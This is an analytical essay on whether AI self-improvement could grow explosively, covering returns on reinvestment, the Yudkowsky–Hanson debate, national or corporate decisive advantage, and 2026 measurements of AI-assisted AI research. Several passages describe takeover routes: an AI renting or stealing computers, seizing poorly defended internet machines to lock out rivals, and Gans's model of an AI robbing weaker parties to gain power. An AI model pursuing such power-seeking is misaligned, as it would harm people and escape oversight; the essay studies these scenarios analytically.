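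## Whether intelligence grows as invested money does

Someone with money can invest it to get more, and a machine that thinks well can likewise think about how to make itself think better. In the 2014 reading group, Grace asked what difference between money and intelligence could make people expect intelligence to grow explosively but invested money to grow only steadily.

The answer depends on how the yearly gain changes as the total grows. Suppose that *A* is the amount somebody has, *c* is a constant, and the amount gained each year is

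$$\frac{dA}{dt} = cA^{\varphi}$$

For a savings account, φ is 1. Twice the balance earns twice the interest, so the account grows at a constant percentage rate. If φ is 0.5, somebody with four times as much gains only twice as much a year, so the percentage rate falls as the total grows. If φ is 1.5, somebody with four times as much gains eight times as much a year, so the percentage rate rises. People who expect an intelligence explosion think that φ for intelligence is above 1.

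For large fortunes it is probably a little below 1. Shares in Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's company, gained about 20% a year between 1965 and 2024, roughly double the return on large American companies overall. Buffett still warned for decades that Berkshire's size would lower its returns, because only enormous investments could affect them. A participant in Grace's thread added that people consume more as their income rises, which leaves them less to reinvest.

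Another participant replied to Grace that improving one's own mind would be an entirely new field of investment. Modern economic growth looks steady to people who live with it but would look explosive to anyone from before the industrial era. The newness of the field is a reason to expect high returns at first, but it doesn't show how long they would last. Railways were once a new field too, and their high early returns didn't last.

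A third reply was that much of the growth would be invisible. Someone who became 10,000 times better at building houses and built one for himself would add nothing to the local economy unless he sold it. A superintelligence might resemble a large island whose internal trade outsiders never see. This is a reason market statistics could miss an explosion, but not a reason to expect one. A further suggestion was that new AI techniques often need only a fraction of the hardware that already exists, so a successful system could expand at once without new chips.

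### Thinking that pays for more thinking

The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine better than people at all such work could design still better machines. He thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treats this as an open question about "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much thinking ability an AI gains by using the ability it has to develop faster computers or better algorithms.

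He illustrates the question with the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron in the pile, counting those that escaped without splitting an atom, led on average to *k* new neutrons. If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies out. Fermi's pile had a *k* of 1.0006, and its neutrons doubled every two minutes until he shut it down after 28 minutes. It grew that slowly only because a few of the neutrons emerged late. If the neutrons that emerged immediately had given the same *k* on their own, the pile would have doubled every tenth of a second, and its 14 doublings would have taken 1.4 seconds.

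Fermi could calculate in advance when the chain reaction in his nuclear pile would become self-sustaining. Nobody understands thinking well enough to do the same for an AI's self-improvement, so Yudkowsky describes what would happen at different levels of return.

Returns could be so poor that self-improvement stalls. Suppose an AI's gain in ability is the base-10 logarithm of the work it puts in. With 1,000 units of work, it gains 3 units of ability. If it adds those 3 units to its work, its gain rises only to 3.0013, and further rounds add almost nothing. With returns like these, millions of copies of von Neumann would achieve little more than one copy would.

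If returns were only slightly above the threshold, AI would gradually speed up growth until the whole economy doubled in size every one to twelve months. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson, who had not confirmed that it was a fair description. No single AI would matter much in this scenario, because the world's other researchers would contribute far more to its improvement than it could.

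Yudkowsky himself argues for much higher returns. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it took to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains apparently did not become drastically harder to produce. And people made all their later discoveries without being able to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, whereas an AI could use its gains to make its own mind larger and faster. It could begin by renting or stealing computers, without first building a chip factory.

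The second of these arguments is better than the one about evolution, which is weak evidence of how hard engineers would find the same task. But people have long reinvested in aids to thinking, including writing, universities and computers, and the economies of rich countries have grown roughly exponentially for a long time. For Yudkowsky to be right, direct changes to a mind must yield much larger gains than these aids did.

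### Improvements that spread

Hanson doubts that one machine could keep its improvements to itself. In his 2008 exchange with Yudkowsky, he imagined a company called UberTool whose tools help improve each other. UberTool plans to keep the improvements secret until its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working, and why it should be more plausible with a small team of AIs in place of the company.

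Hanson's real example was Douglas Engelbart, who realised by 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team gave the first public demonstration of a computer mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson thinks that even seeing modern software wouldn't have saved it, because useful tools depend on thousands of small insights that accumulate among a large community of builders and users.

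Yudkowsky replied that what matters is how quickly a competitor's output becomes its input. By this standard, Engelbart's work is a weak test, since a mouse may save a programmer time but doesn't make her smarter. He preferred the precedent of the human brain, which did let humans take over from other animals.

Hanson also listed conditions that limit how far a winner can pull ahead, including information leaks, shared standards and dependence on suppliers. He thinks information leaks more easily than it once did, and that this is why farming and industry spread to many groups while the first successful form of life apparently left no rivals. Yudkowsky pointed out that although many people can use the same design, an AI that took over all the poorly defended computers on the internet could keep other AIs out of them. Much of their disagreement depends on whether an AI's lead would consist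 mainly of ideas, which others can copy, or of hardware, which they can't.

So far, ideas in AI have spread quickly. Forethought notes that the Chinese company behind DeepSeek-R1 copied and improved on American training methods, and that OpenAI made systems like o1 much easier to reproduce when it announced the model with a graph of how performance rose with computing.

An inventor may also have good reasons to share. Grace remarks that the lone inventor of writing could reasonably have expected it to speed up every later invention. Even so, the inventor should probably not have kept it secret to seize power, because writing is far more useful when other people can read. In a guest note for the same discussion, Paul Christiano similarly expects small groups to sell or lease most new technologies, because a group that kept one to itself would do further research more slowly than the rest of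 the world unless its advantage outweighed its small size.

### How far a small actor has to grow

The reading group took from Christiano's note its estimate that a billion-dollar team would need a 10,000-fold rise in productivity. World output in 2014 was about $80 trillion, so a rise that large would have given the team only about an eighth of it.

A billion-dollar team would have needed a rise of somewhat under 2,000-fold to match the world's military spending, compared with about 80,000-fold to match the world's output. Matching military spending is therefore much easier, but it would still require an extraordinary advantage.

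It is easier to see what such an advantage involves by asking how long it would take to build up. An actor with 1% of the world's resources faces others with 99%, so it has to grow 99-fold relative to them before it holds half. In general, an actor that starts with a share *s* and grows by a fraction *g* a year relative to everyone else reaches half after

$$t = \frac{\ln\left(\frac{1-s}{s}\right)}{\ln(1+g)}$$

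| Starting share | Gains 10% a year on the rest | Doubles yearly | Doubles every three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 48 years | 6.6 years | 1.7 years |
| 0.01% | 97 years | 13.3 years | 3.3 years |
| One millionth | 145 years | 19.9 years | 5.0 years |

The starting share matters much less than the growth rate. An actor that started with a millionth of the world's resources and doubled its holdings every three months would reach half long before an actor that started with 1% and gained 10% a year. Charlotte, who is smarter but poorer than David, could overtake him if her intelligence gave her a much higher growth rate and she could keep it up.

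All these rates are relative to the rest of the world, which may be improving too. Grace observes that most improvements to an AI project's system come from outside until the project does most of that work itself, which suggests that outsiders are also advancing quickly. If the actor with 1% doubled every year while everyone else grew by 50%, it would need 16 years to reach half instead of 6.6.

### One country, or one company

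Forethought tentatively argues that economic growth could give a country a decisive strategic advantage without any attack on its rivals. Once AI and robots can do all human work, a country could spend its output on building more of them, which would produce more output to spend on building still more. Growth would then get faster as the economy got bigger. Forethought acknowledges that most economists don't expect growth to accelerate that much.

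In its illustration, an economy that starts at size *Y*₀ reaches the following size after *t* years, where *k* sets the speed:

$$Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{1 - kY_0t}$$

Suppose an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. One economy starts at size 2 and initially grows by 5% a year, while another starts at size 1 and initially grows by 2.5%. After 19 years the first has reached 40 and the second only 1.9, so the first economy's share of their combined output has risen from 67% to 95%.

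Trade complicates this, because if the United States produced 25% of world output and the other countries traded freely with one another, they would form the larger economy and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs to start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. Forethought thinks the United States could reach that share if AI did for it what the industrial revolution did for Britain, and notes that the United States and its allies together already have more than half.

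No country makes everything it needs. A country that stopped trading would have to build its own chipmaking machines, for example, most of which come from a few foreign suppliers. Forethought replies that if a sudden break cut every country's output to a third of its previous level, the leader would keep its share of the total. The leader might also reduce its trade gradually, or use the threat of a break to negotiate better terms.

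The objection Forethought finds most convincing is that other countries would copy the leading country's technology. American AI would be most valuable when combined with workers and factories, most of which are in other countries. An American system might teach workers in a German factory to build advanced robots, and the robots would then be in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to stop American companies from making very profitable sales. Forethought concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a determined and well-coordinated effort to keep others from copying its technology.

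A temporary lead might become permanent in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth, so whoever collected the rest would have a far larger economy. But a country with 60% of world output might get only 60% of this energy, unless arriving first let it take nearly all of it.

Forethought also considers a single company, which is closer to the sceptic's billionaire. In its example, the company has a monopoly on the best AI and acquires $1 trillion of factories and equipment, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. If the company's capital doubled every month, it would reach $512 trillion in nine months. If it doubled once a year, catching up would take nearly nine years, and by then competitors would probably have good AI of their own. Forethought at first expected capital to double about once a year after AI could do all human work. It later judged faster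 growth more plausible because it assumed AI would improve a great deal before the industrial expansion began.

These arguments describe a world in which wealth itself would lead to domination, so the failure of past billionaires to rule the world wouldn't be evidence against the arguments. Those billionaires' fortunes grew inside economies that were growing too. But Forethought deliberately leaves out war and military intervention, and a government could seize a company's factories long before they outnumbered everyone else's.

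### Paying for the power to take more

The economist Joshua Gans starts with an AI that owns nothing. Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, describes a "jungle" economy in which anyone can take everything from anyone weaker. People differ in strength, and the AI begins with none. It can become stronger, but this costs resources. If *f*(*s*) is what people of strength *s* own and *c*(*y*) is the cost of reaching strength *y*, the AI chooses *y* to make its net gain as large as possible:

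$$\int_0^y f(s)\,ds - c(y)$$

The AI ends up with everything if each increase in strength gains it more resources than the increase uses, and if it can make each increase with resources it has already taken. The first increase must therefore require no resources. Gans mentions persuasion and trade as the usual suggestions for how an AI would begin.

Suppose 20 people each own $100, and an AI can rob them in order from weakest to strongest. The first robbery costs it nothing, the seventh costs $500, and each of the others costs $60. After six robberies the AI has taken $600 and spent $300, leaving it with $300. Robbing all 20 would leave it with $420, but it is $200 short of the cost of the seventh robbery. A rich partner could lend it the difference, or a cleverer AI might find a cheaper way to carry out that robbery.

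Gans assumes that the weaker people can't join forces, which makes the AI's task much easier than it would be in reality. But he also argues that an AI might choose not to seek power at all. He assumes that an AI can improve only by building other AIs with specialised goals. An AI that specialised in gaining power would become stronger than its maker and keep whatever it took. The maker would foresee this and never switch it on, for the same reason that people worry about switching on a superintelligence.

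This conclusion depends heavily on how self-improvement works. An AI that could upgrade itself directly, or build a specialist that reliably shared its goal, would have no reason to avoid doing so. People could also build a power-seeking AI themselves.

### Whether AI research has begun to feed itself

AI companies now use their systems to do AI research, so economists can begin to estimate whether the returns are high enough for an explosion. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if companies added no more researchers or computers. They measure the quality of algorithms, *A*, by how little computing it takes to train a model of a given ability. Progress speeds up by itself if

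$$\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A} + \varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

Each ε is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. The first term is φ from the start of this section, the effect of past progress on the rate of new progress. Studies of industries from farming to semiconductors put it well below 1, because good ideas become harder to find. The second term describes the loop that AI adds, in which better algorithms produce more capable models (*C*), which help to find better algorithms. If the first term were 0.4 and the second 0.7, the total would be 1.1 and progress would accelerate, although neither effect would be enough alone.

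Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. The researchers calculate that progress would keep accelerating on its own if each extra point made research at least 15% more productive.

They estimate the actual effect from a March 2026 survey of 130 employees on Anthropic's research teams, reported in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the company's Mythos Preview model as without AI. Spread over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8, this is an increase of 9% a point. To reach the threshold, AI would have had to make researchers more than nine times as productive over those 16 points.

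Anthropic itself expects that the true gain was somewhat below fourfold, and research depends on computing, which AI doesn't multiply in the same way. Both are reasons to think 9% is too high. But the 9% is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect per point has been rising.

The threshold is at least as uncertain. It is calculated by assuming that algorithms improve threefold a year while research effort also triples. One estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite is a tenfold improvement. If that were right and effort had only tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and AI would already have passed it. If effort had also risen tenfold, the threshold would return to 15%. Two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" in a note for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid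 acceleration.

Anthropic has published other measurements, all of its own work and its own products:

- Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026, compared with a low single-digit percentage before February 2025.
- The typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, which Anthropic says almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.
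- On a test of speeding up code that trains a small model, Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold improvement in May 2025 and Mythos Preview a 52-fold improvement in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours for a fourfold improvement.
- Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February 2026, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The figure is for August 2026.

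"Leads" means that Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. It didn't work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that companies have no standard way to measure this, and that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work. The share of tasks that Claude leads also doesn't measure how much faster research has become, just as the surge in code on GitHub didn't measure the rise in finished software, which was much smaller.

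Anthropic gives an example of more open-ended research, on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two people closed 23% of the gap between a poor result and the ideal one. Claude agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method didn't transfer well to full-scale models.

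AI may also run out of easy improvements. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent with a robot that picks the low apples and leaves the high ones to people. METR tested this with a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People had already made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, with each further 1% taking roughly 16 hours of work. The Decoder reported that six AI models, starting from one of the later records with up to $10,000 each to spend, made only small contributions. Anthropic's 52-fold improvement probably came from code with many more easy gains left in it.

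Rapid progress on one part of the work can stall. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI makes one of them almost free. Training then costs about half as much, and further work on that process can save little more. Cunningham and colleagues expect progress to come in such spurts. They think AI might improve quickly at tasks with easily checked answers, such as mathematics and programming, and more slowly at other work.

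Money could close some of the gap between 9% and 15%. More capable models earn more revenue, which pays for more computers, which help to produce more capable models. In the full version of the condition, Cunningham and colleagues add the strengths of this money loop and the research loop, and the total has to exceed 1. On their rough figures, the research loop contributes a little under 0.6, so the money loop would have to supply the other 0.4 or so. They haven't estimated the money loop's strength yet, and they expect it to work more slowly than the research loop.

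Spending is rising. Willison (2026) reproduced an OpenAI chart showing that its median researcher's spending on AI rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 a day in late August. He guesses that the steepest part of the rise began when staff got access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. The chart shows how much OpenAI was willing to spend on extra thinking, but not how much research it got in return. People outside the companies can also slow this loop. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centres.
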